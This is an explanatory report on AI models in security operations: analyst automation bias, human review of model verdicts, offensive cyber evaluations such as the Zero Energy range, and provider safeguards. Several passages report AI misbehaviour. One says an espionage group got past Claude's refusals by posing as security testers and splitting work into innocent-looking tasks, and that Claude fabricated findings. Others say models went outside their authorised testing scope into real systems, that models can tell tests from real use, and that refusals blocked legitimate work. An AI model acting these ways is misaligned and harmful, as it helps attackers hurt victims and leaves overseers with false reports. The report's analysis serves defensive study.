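These numbers come from one attack and one quiet period, so they aren't forecasts. They still show why detection alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. GPT-5-mini was the only model that identified the attack in every run, but it would have saved analysts no reviews, because it answered "uncertain" in every run without an attack. In 98% of those runs it requested a second round of searches before answering, which added computing costs without settling whether there was an attack.

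Eilertsen and colleagues argue that unnecessary reviews are better than missed attacks. That is right for a single alert, but a SOC has limited staff. If half of all alerts come back as uncertain, analysts will examine each one less carefully and may start to accept wrong verdicts.

An uncertain answer is much more useful if the model also names the evidence that would settle the case, such as the owner of a device or a list of planned maintenance. Software can sometimes fetch that evidence without an analyst. A SOC can also look for patterns among its uncertain alerts. At the university, one common service accounted for most of the uncertain alerts that turned out to be benign, so a single reliable record of who was allowed to use that service might have resolved them.

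## Whether human review catches the errors

Most of the safeguards described so far end with a person who checks the model's output. A reviewer examines the file that a scanner held back, approves an agent's request to isolate a computer, or reads a draft report before closing the case. These safeguards work only if the reviewer notices when the model is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated verdict without checking it enough. Liu and Gao summarise research that distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by blocking a harmless address because the tool flagged it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the tool did not flag.

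### Microsoft's phishing trial

Employees report many suspicious emails to their security operations center (SOC), and most turn out to be harmless. Microsoft sells an agent that sorts these emails. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested it with 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft, who each judged 25 emails as malicious or harmless.

Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 unaided analysts received their emails in random order. The 56 assisted analysts saw the agent's verdict on each email, could read its explanation, and received the flagged emails first. Another 59 analysts received the emails in the same order as the assisted group but didn't know that an agent had arranged them.

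The emails came from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created mistakes to see how analysts would respond. He reversed some verdicts and attached explanations that fitted the emails. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 got an explanation written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each analyst received one malicious email marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious, with both verdicts attributed to the agent. These errors gave the agent an apparent precision and recall of 80%, close to Microsoft's measurements on larger samples.

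The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email. The unaided analysts judged the same kinds of email without seeing a verdict.

| Email | Assisted analysts wrong | Unaided analysts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and the agent said so | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, and the agent said so | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, but the agent called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, but the agent called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

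Bono concludes that assisted analysts did not accept the agent's alarms without checking them. They accepted false alarms only slightly more often than unaided analysts made the same mistake, and they spent about 50% longer on malicious emails. But each analyst saw just one planted false alarm, so the trial can't rule out that assistance raised the error rate by up to about 25 percentage points. Both groups also misjudged roughly half of the emails used for the false alarms, so human review removed only about half of the agent's false alarms.

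The evidence is much clearer for errors of omission. About 26 of the 56 assisted analysts missed the malicious email that the agent had cleared, compared with about nine of the 52 unaided analysts. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but because the groups were small, the true gap could be from about 12 to 46 percentage points.

The unaided analysts missed fewer malicious emails partly because they were more suspicious of all emails. They wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent would have cleared, while assisted analysts flagged 14%. The agent's "harmless" verdict made analysts less likely to flag an email whether or not it was malicious.

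Some of this deference was reasonable. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a rule for deciding when to escalate an alert. An analyst should do so when the probability of an attack is at least

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).

Bono's scoring gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email, so analysts maximised their expected score by calling an email malicious when the chance that it was malicious exceeded 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. He had also told the assisted analysts that the agent's "harmless" verdicts were 95% correct. They therefore started with a 5% chance that a cleared email was malicious, and needed fairly strong evidence to justify disagreeing with the agent. In a real SOC, a missed attack may do 100 times as much harm as a false alarm.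 The threshold would then be about 1%, so every email the agent had cleared would be worth investigating.

The order of the emails may also have contributed. Assisted analysts always reached the wrongly cleared email after the five flagged ones, when most of the remaining emails were harmless. The group that received the same order without the verdicts could show how much this mattered, but Bono doesn't report that group's error rates by kind of email.

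### What the gain in speed measures

Bono calculated that assisted analysts would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as unaided analysts if they reviewed only the emails the agent flagged and software closed the rest, which is how Microsoft's product worked at the time. In the trial, the assisted analysts judged all 25 emails.

The 6.5 also assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. With the planted errors included, and with 20% of the emails malicious instead of 12%, the gain falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from not reviewing the emails the agent cleared, and only about 17% from its verdicts and explanations. When assisted analysts reviewed everything, they took about 50 minutes, compared with 57 for unaided analysts, a difference that could be due to chance. (Bono's table labels these times as seconds, but nobody could judge 25 emails in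 50 seconds.)

An organisation therefore gets most of the speed gain by letting software close emails that no person has seen, and most of the risk comes from the same practice.

### Whether people can skip the "harmless" verdicts

Bono recommends against showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared. He argues that this would have little benefit because analysts are likely to agree with the agent anyway.

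His own results don't support this well. Suppose the agent clears 400 emails, of which 20 (5%) are malicious. The table applies the trial's error rates and average times to these emails.

| Method | Malicious emails missed | Harmless emails wrongly flagged | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic closure | 20 | 0 | None |
| Assisted review | About 9 | About 53 | About 12 hours |
| Unaided review | About 3 | About 133 | About 16 hours |

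Assisted review is much worse than unaided review at finding these emails, but it still finds 11 that automatic closure would miss. Finding each one takes an analyst a little over an hour, plus the time to deal with about five false alarms. That could be time well spent if one of the emails would have led to a stolen administrator password, but it might not be if other controls would have stopped most of the attacks.

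Bono also reports no statistically significant loss of recall from automatic closure, and concludes that the productivity gains do not reduce protection. With the planted errors included, recall was 70% with automatic closure and 79% for unaided analysts. After he adjusted for the analysts' experience, the estimated loss was four percentage points. He wanted to test whether recall would stay within about three points of manual work, but the trial was too small to show that it did. It is more useful to compare automatic closure with assisted analysts who review everything. His figures imply that these analysts would find about 81% of the malicious emails, roughly as many as unaided analysts, with less than half as many false alarms.

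The case for reviewing closed alerts is much weaker if the agent rarely misses an attack. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an agent missed 14 of 475 real incidents, or about 3%, and correctly dismissed 73% of the false ones. It puts the typical detection rate of experienced analysts at 85% to 90%. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts with 20 real attacks, such an agent would wrongly close about one attack for every 1,200 alerts it closed. At two minutes per alert, an analyst would have to review closed alerts for about 40 hours for each missed attack they came across. The models in Canale's simulation dismissed 31% to 44% of attacks, which would leave one missed attack in every 100 to 140 closed alerts. A SOC needs to know its own agent's miss rate before it decides to skip the review.

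### What the trial leaves out

The planted errors did not come from an attack. Bono used emails that the agent had recognised as malicious, and people may also find such emails relatively easy to recognise. An email that deceives the agent might also deceive people more often, in which case unaided reviewers would catch fewer errors than the trial suggests. An attacker could also plant text that leads the model to write a more persuasive explanation than Bono's generic ones, and assisted analysts might then miss more errors.

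Microsoft was testing its own product, and the recommendation to skip cleared emails matches how that product already worked. But Bono planted errors that the agent had not made and published the results that count most against his conclusion, so his data are more useful than his interpretation of them.

The analysts were also using the agent for the first time, in a session of about an hour, and their pay depended on speed and accuracy. The trial couldn't show whether they would check as carefully after six months of mostly correct verdicts from the agent.

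### How checking declines in daily work

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners between January 2025 and April 2026 and asked them to rate five risks of language models. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, above hallucination. One SOC manager said that analysts who find that a tool works well will eventually "skip the review, because it's easier", then keep skipping it until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output.

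They attributed over-reliance mainly to people rather than to the technology. Inexperienced analysts trust suggestions more readily, and constant use of the model weakens any analyst's ability to investigate independently. Overworked or exhausted analysts are tempted to accept an answer, especially when the model explains it coherently. Some analysts may also feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine.

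Some interviewees argued that only experts can reliably spot language models' mistakes, yet many people expect the models to help junior analysts most. If juniors learn the job by approving the models' drafts, a SOC may eventually have fewer people who can recognise a bad one.

The ratings reflect what practitioners fear, not how often the harm occurs. Thurner and colleagues chose the five risks and defined each one for the interviewees, which may have influenced the answers. Over-reliance and hallucination are hard to rank separately because much of the harm from a fabricated finding comes from people believing it. One interviewee observed that over-reliance would not matter if the model never made mistakes.

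Most of the interviewees wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to a person. Models that do this dismiss fewer attacks but raise more alarms, and research that Liu and Gao cite links frequent false alarms to people ignoring their tools.

Checking also takes time that the tools are supposed to save. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from cybersecurity forums on Reddit and found that the effort of checking was one of the main reasons practitioners allowed models little autonomy. The posts date from December 2022 to September 2025, so many of them concern much weaker models than today's, and the researchers couldn't confirm who wrote them.

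Analysts at the university SOC followed a pattern similar to the one in Microsoft's trial. Counts published by Banstola and colleagues show that analysts lowered the verdict in eight of the 30 cases that the Companion had labelled malicious, but kept its verdict in all 38 cases that it had labelled benign. Those 38 verdicts may all have been correct, so the counts don't show whether analysts reviewed them carefully or accepted them automatically.

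The analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 cases. In one of these, an analyst asked where a suspicious domain had come from and discovered that the Companion had invented it. Banstola and colleagues counted only this case as a fabrication, not the mistaken infostealer report. They see such catches as evidence that the analysts remained vigilant. By the last two weeks, however, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Also, only experienced analysts had access, and they used an experimental tool at their own risk, which probably made them more careful.

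### Editing incident summaries at Google

A reviewer who has to rewrite a draft may check it more thoroughly than one who only approves it. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested unedited and edited drafts with 18 Google analysts and 50 real incidents. Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, wrote a short summary of each incident from the investigators' notes.

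Analysts compared these drafts with the summaries that people had written at the time, without being told which was which, and preferred the human version in 61% of 211 comparisons. They criticised the model's summary for missing details in 35% of the comparisons, but people also left things out, and analysts credited the model's summary with useful details in 41%. Factual errors were the clearer difference, with analysts criticising the model's summary for them in 42% of the comparisons and the human summary in only 4%. In one comparison, the model wrote that malware had been blocked before it could run, although its first stage had run.

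In the next experiment, analysts edited 75 of the model's drafts. They made at least one factual correction in 59% of the drafts and changed about a quarter of the text in a typical one. Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited draft in 77% of 150 comparisons.

That is good evidence that a model and an editor together can produce better summaries, but it does not show that the editor catches every error. The two judges said which summaries they preferred but did not count the remaining mistakes. The original authors may also have been under more pressure than the editors, because they were writing during real work rather than for an experiment. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance.

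The editors also had the advantage of the investigators' complete notes, so they could check each sentence against a record. An editor who has only a model's summary of raw logs can't do that. One Google analyst valued writing the summary personally because it was a chance to confirm that the investigation had answered its original questions. An organisation that automates the writing may lose that check without realising it.

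### Showing the evidence

The simplest change to an interface is to put the original evidence next to the model's claim. The Companion's first version reported its search results as text, and analysts were reluctant to use even correct ones. Banstola and colleagues then had ordinary software attach a screenshot of each page the Companion consulted. Analysts used the Companion on almost none of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks and on 48% in the last four, although the researchers also made other changes during that time.

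The model produced only text, so it couldn't fabricate these screenshots. An analyst could therefore confirm a search result in seconds without repeating the search. But the study measured how often analysts used the drafts, not whether they made fewer mistakes. A genuine screenshot can also support a false conclusion, as one of the infostealer's VirusTotal page would have in the campus case.

An explanation written by the model is weaker protection because the same model produced the verdict. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Screenshots meet that condition for a simple lookup, but not for finding what a summary left out.

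The design of the explanation may matter too. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each judge 16 simulated alerts, with four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
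| Confidence, with written reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Less experienced participants sometimes accepted fluent written reasons uncritically. Participants were more accurate with explanations of what would change the verdict, perhaps because these gave them something to test. But Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, doesn't separate the alerts the AI got right from those it got wrong, so the higher accuracy could mean that participants caught more errors or only that they accepted more correct advice. The 20-second judgements in the study are also very different from a real investigation.

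### Asking for a judgement first

An interface can hide the model's verdict until the analyst has recorded their own. This is a cognitive forcing measure, which interrupts automatic acceptance. It also helps against planted text, because an analyst who has already read the original log entry can notice if the model's summary gives a different source address.

According to *AI Watchdog*, such measures reduce automation bias in single, separate decisions more reliably than explanations do. But in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias. Neither result comes from a SOC, where analysts make many similar decisions in a shift and might start entering a quick guess just to reveal the answer.

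People may also resist the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

Judging by Microsoft's trial, analysts who reviewed the 400 cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdicts would flag about 17 of the 20 malicious ones and about 133 harmless ones. Someone would have to resolve these roughly 150 disagreements with the agent, in addition to the 16 hours of initial review. A SOC could reasonably require this for alerts about administrators' accounts or essential servers, but few would have enough analyst time to do it for every email.

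### Sampling closed alerts

Reviewing a random sample of the cases the model has closed takes less work. Kramer and colleagues suggest something similar for incident summaries, because they expect tired reviewers to miss some errors. The reviewers should not see the model's verdict, because they may repeat its mistakes and make it look better than it is.

Sampling works well when errors are common. If 5% of the closed emails are malicious, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Unaided analysts would miss some malicious emails, but they would still have about a 92% chance of finding at least one, and reviewing the sample would take them roughly two and a half hours. If only one closed alert in 1,200 is an attack, a sample of 60 has a 5% chance of containing one, and the SOC would need to sample about 3,600 alerts to reach 95%.

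Reviewing a sample measures the model's error rate but doesn't catch most of the errors. In the example of 400 emails, reviewing 60 would find two or three of the 20 malicious ones and leave the rest closed. The measurement is still valuable, since only a quarter of respondents to the SANS survey said their organisation tracked recall. A SOC can use it to decide whether to keep automatic closure, restrict it to certain kinds of alert, or stop using it.

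Random sampling is inefficient against an attacker who targets a particular kind of alert. A SOC could take extra samples where a mistake would do the most damage, or where the verdict depends on text that an outsider could write. It could also mix a few known attacks into the reviewers' work, as Bono did, to measure how often the reviewers miss one.

Another model can examine every closed alert, which people can't. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found that a model that reviewed its work in the same context sometimes introduced new errors. The paper's system, AIDA, reviews each conclusion in a separate context and requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. It cut the share of attacks missed from 40.4% to 3.1%, using the same model and the same access to evidence. The result comes from the researchers' own benchmark, and the paper recommends human review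 for decisions with serious consequences. A SOC could use such a reviewer to choose which closed alerts a person should examine, but it would also need a random sample to find the mistakes that both models make.

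## How the same skills serve attackers

A model can be dangerous even when it makes no mistakes for human reviewers to catch. If it can find real flaws in a company's software or work out how the company's network fits together, it has skills that an intruder also wants.

This dual use exposes an organisation in three ways. Attackers can use the defender's model or a similar one. They can also break into the defender's tool, which may have broad permissions and a list of unrepaired flaws. Finally, a capable agent can go beyond its assigned task and enter systems it is not authorised to access, even without an attacker.

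### Code review and network mapping

A model that reviews code looks for places where an outsider's input could make a program do something its developers didn't intend. An attacker who has the code can run the same search and exploit the flaws instead of repairing them. Reproducible tests help maintainers reject false reports, but they also help attackers, because a test that triggers a vulnerability is already a large part of an attack. According to the security company MindFort, GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws during pre-release testing and combined them. OpenAI reported them to the software's maintainers. An intruder with the same result could have used it in an attack for which no repair existed.

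Network mapping means listing an organisation's machines, the services they run and the connections between them. Defenders do it to find forgotten servers and judge how far an intruder could spread, while intruders do it to find the machines worth reaching. In a 2025 espionage campaign, attackers had Claude map a victim's internal network and identify its databases, a task the victim's own security team might also have given it.

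The two uses differ in whether the user has permission, which neither the code nor the map shows. The user's claim to have permission is often the only evidence a model has, which is one reason providers vet the users of their least restricted models.

### The Zero Energy evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how well recent models can attack a network without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack.

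The Zero Energy range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI had planted a weak route into its earlier ranges but left none in this one. The model started on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows computers.

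| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The time of about five hours in some headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. That run cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI found that both Astra models did original research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. No model had completed an earlier AISI range, a small and weakly defended network with a planted route, until April 2026.

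The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Software on the simulated computers blocked some malicious behaviour automatically, but there was no SOC and nobody responded to the attack. A human response could make a large difference in an attack lasting 15 hours, since the human reviewers in Canale's simulation typically contained the attacks they caught in about half an hour.

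A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares the models' position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The results are therefore better evidence about spreading through a network than about breaking in from outside. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons and had not installed the latest patches. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

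Twelve successes in twelve runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably defeat this one network, but not what share of real networks it could defeat. Results were more mixed on *FrontierCyber*, a set of challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling" because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve its performance. But the test may overstate what would happen to a company that watches its network, because AISI did not test whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) estimates that models able to automate campaigns lasting months could be a few years away.

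OpenAI's highest rating for cyber capability is "Critical". A model qualifies if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. AISI believes its results support this rating for both Astra models.

A defender could order the same run as a security test. Zero Energy's designers and reviewers had not planned any way in, but a model found one for what a consultant charges for an hour or two of work. A company that ran such a test on a copy of its own network could close any route the model found before an intruder used it.

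### An espionage campaign that used Claude Code

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. A group was using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

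The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from searching for vulnerabilities to breaking in and the choice of which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, which included looking for vulnerabilities, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators posed as employees of security firms carrying out defensive tests and divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate.

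The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source testing tools and wrote little malware. The model therefore mainly added speed and scale, since it could work on several targets at once and make several requests per second.

Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude. It also sells Claude, and it presents the episode as a reason for security teams to adopt AI, noting that its own investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence. But its account includes details that hurt its reputation, such as how easily the operators deceived the model.

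### What invented results cost an attacker

Anthropic reports that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during these attacks. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Fabrication therefore harms attackers too, though often less than it harms defenders. An attacker can test an invented password by trying it, while an analyst has no comparable test for an invented attribution. But a failed login leaves a record that a SOC can notice, and when a model exaggerates the value of stolen documents, someone may have to read them to find out.

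Anthropic doesn't report how many results were false or how much time the operators lost to them. In its example of a break-in, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work. If that was typical, the operators either checked very little or did much of their checking outside these reviews. A handful of intrusions succeeded despite the fabricated results.

The Claude models of September 2025 are also far behind current ones. In Zero Energy, a model had to gain real administrative control, so an invented success would not have counted. The two Astra models still succeeded in all 23 completed runs. The models may have made false claims during these runs, but the network's responses would have exposed many of them.

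### Attacks reported in 2026

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November 2026, advises organisations on attacks that combine AI agents with software built for authorised security testing. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

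The attacks that the NCSC describes exploited no new weaknesses, and the AI tools gave attackers no new abilities. The agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Some attackers used cheap open models, so a large provider's safeguards would not have stopped them. Faisal (2026) adds in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks interrupted services, while others gave the attackers access they could use later.

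Two intrusions that the consultancy Ankura summarised in July 2026 fit this description. In one, an attacker stole data and shut down parts of the victim's cloud services to increase the pressure to pay. Neither intrusion used new malware or a previously unknown flaw, but AI reduced the time needed to link familiar steps.

The NCSC does not give the number of incidents, so the size of the rise is unclear. Investigators may also have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks, which would make the rise look larger than it was. The agency says these attacks are currently noisy and easy to detect, but it would have missed any quiet ones. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar warning from researchers at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and services.

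### When the defender's tool is the target

An intruder who takes over a security tool gains whatever access the organisation gave it. SecurityHQ's *Threat Insights* (2026) describes an outside firm that managed a client's backups through an online portal with super-administrator rights over the client's computers. An intruder got into the portal through an account that lacked a second login check, and the attack ended in ransomware. An AI agent that can run commands on every machine creates the same risk, although this portal was not an AI tool. Attackers can also misuse such an agent through planted instructions, as Nakajima showed with Velociraptor.

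A tool for finding vulnerabilities is valuable to an intruder even if it can't change anything. Suppose it confirms 30 flaws a week and the developers repair 20. After ten weeks, its list contains 100 unrepaired flaws, possibly with a reproducible test for each. An intruder who copied the list would not have to search for flaws.

In the espionage campaign, Claude kept organised notes on the services, passwords and data it had found, which let one operator take over from another without repeating the work. A defender's network map and list of flaws would give an intruder many of the same advantages.

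A company can reduce this risk by storing the tests separately from the descriptions of the flaws, limiting access to both, and deleting tests it no longer needs. Repairing flaws faster also makes the list of flaws less valuable to attackers. A company that buys a better scanner without hiring anyone to fix what it finds may end up with a longer list to protect.

### When an agent exceeds its scope

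Security testers work within a scope, an agreement that states which systems they may attack. A model can go outside that scope without hostile instructions, because the easiest route to its goal passes through a system the agreement doesn't cover. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, several models got into real systems while undergoing security tests, mostly by basic means. The models came from four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

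OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, but Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests found scope violations and gaps in monitoring. Both accounts can be correct. A newer model may exceed its scope less often and still be more dangerous overall, because it can do much more damage when it does.

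Telling an agent to stay in scope is therefore not enough. The organisation also needs technical barriers, such as the test network with no internet connection that AISI used for Zero Energy. But people can make mistakes when they build these barriers. The setup error in Zero Energy gave the models access that AISI had not intended, although everything they could reach was still inside the simulation.

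### Why attackers can automate more easily

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now. An attack either works or fails, and an automated tool can use that result to keep improving. Defenders often lack such clear feedback, because a week without incidents may mean that a new measure worked or that nobody attacked.

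Mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker who fails can usually try again, but a faulty repair or firewall rule can take down the systems the defender was protecting. Chismon therefore believes a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. In Barnes's simulated intrusions, the models often acted against harmless machines and users, which supports this concern.

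The argument is much weaker for code review. A developer with a reproducible test for a flaw can run it before and after the repair, and so gets almost as clear a signal of success as an attacker does. The developer can also try the repair on a copy of the program, where a mistake harms nobody. Defenders can therefore automate this work much more freely than incident response.

### Who reaches a flaw first

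Software companies can search their code before release, when attackers usually can't access it. Defenders also know their own settings, which helps them concentrate on the flaws that matter. Markovic (2026), in *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded once an AI agent checks*, describes an agent that reconsidered 9,967 cloud security findings rated "high". It changed the rating of 75%, and about half of its verdicts relied on evidence from outside the system named in the original finding. An outsider would often lack that evidence and could waste time on flaws that another control makes harmless.

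Developers have fixed far more flaws in 2026. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in early November that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Horne credits AI with helping to find and fix flaws faster, but these totals include flaws that people found without it. The totals that clearly involve AI are smaller, such as the 22 flaws in Firefox and the more than 100 corrections to curl.

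Repairing most of a program's flaws may not be enough to protect it, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and its developers repair 90. If an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each of the other ten, independently of the rest, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

That calculation assumes the attacker's search is independent of the developers'. If both use the same model, the attacker will tend to find flaws the developers have already repaired. If this reduces the chance of finding each remaining flaw to 2%, the attacker's chance of finding at least one falls to about 18%. Defenders therefore benefit most when they get a strong model before attackers do, and they lose much of that benefit if attackers have a better one.

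### How long repairs take to spread

A patch protects only the organisations that have installed it. If 10,000 organisations use a program and half of those still vulnerable install the patch every two weeks, 1,250 remain vulnerable after six weeks. Attackers can also use the published patch to work out where the flaw was. In Anthropic's example, Claude went from scanning a target to gaining a foothold in one to four hours, so even a short delay gives an attacker with a similar tool enough time to break in.

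In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC wrote that AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027, leading to more attacks on systems that lacked the latest patches. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, published in 2026, it told organisations to prepare for a wave of patches that would address decades of accumulated weaknesses. More patches are good for security, but each one takes time to test and install, and a hurried installation can cause an outage.

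Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports on flaws in internet-connected devices, including some that matter to critical infrastructure. Such devices can be especially hard to update, and owners may leave them running for years without an update. A faster search for flaws in these devices can help attackers more than defenders, even if defenders find every flaw first.

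The record of actual attacks gives some support to both sides. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. They still saw no matching rise in exploitation in early November, three weeks before the NCSC announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements can be true if attackers were using AI partly for attacks they would have made anyway.

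Those attacks also relied on old weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys, rather than the new flaws that models were finding. So far, attackers seem to have gained most against organisations that had neglected basic security, while large software makers can now repair their products faster. The NCSC says that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

That may change once attackers can use models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. Zero Energy followed many of the standard practices, and the model defeated it every time, though the range had no security team. Current AI-assisted attacks are noisy enough for a team to notice, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be built for stealth.

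## Access limits, refusals and their cost to defenders

AI providers try to keep attackers from using a capable model's skills while leaving them available to defenders. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run filters on requests and answers, monitor accounts, reserve less restricted models for vetted users, and delay or withhold some releases. This is difficult because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code".

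### What a provider can know about a user

In refusal training, developers reward a model for declining harmful requests, so that it learns to recognise them in general, including an undisguised request to steal passwords. But the model has only the conversation and any attached material, so it can't check a user's claim to have permission. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign exploited this weakness.

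Classifiers that filter requests and answers run separately from the model, so a provider can adjust them without retraining the model. Some examine the model's internal activity as well as its text. But a classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over several, and it has no more information than the model about who has permission.

Providers can monitor accounts over time and restrict or ban any that probe dozens of unrelated organisations. That pattern is better evidence of misuse than any single request, although a security consultant with many clients might produce it too. The provider may not notice the pattern until the user has the answers, and a banned user can try to return under another name.

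Vetted access gives the provider more information about the user. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its current programme, asks applicants for further identification and details of their professional use. It acknowledges that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A genuine professional can still break the rules or have their account stolen by an intruder.

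A provider can avoid judging users by withholding a model, but it must still assess the model before release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that this assessment has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

### How OpenAI released a "Critical" model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out a "Critical" cyber rating for Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company released the model to the public as GPT-6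 Astra two days later.

The rating therefore delayed the model's release and changed its conditions, but did not keep the model from the public. OpenAI strengthened the refusal training and made its safeguards better at connecting separate conversations. The model refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and more defenders were to get access later.

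OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's refusal training. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI chose the tests, and attackers will write new jailbreaks. The 91.5% counts only the model's own refusals, so the complete system might stop more.

A model could also score well on such a test by refusing too much. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison covers requests in general. For security work, OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admitted the limits would prevent some legitimate work on vulnerabilities.

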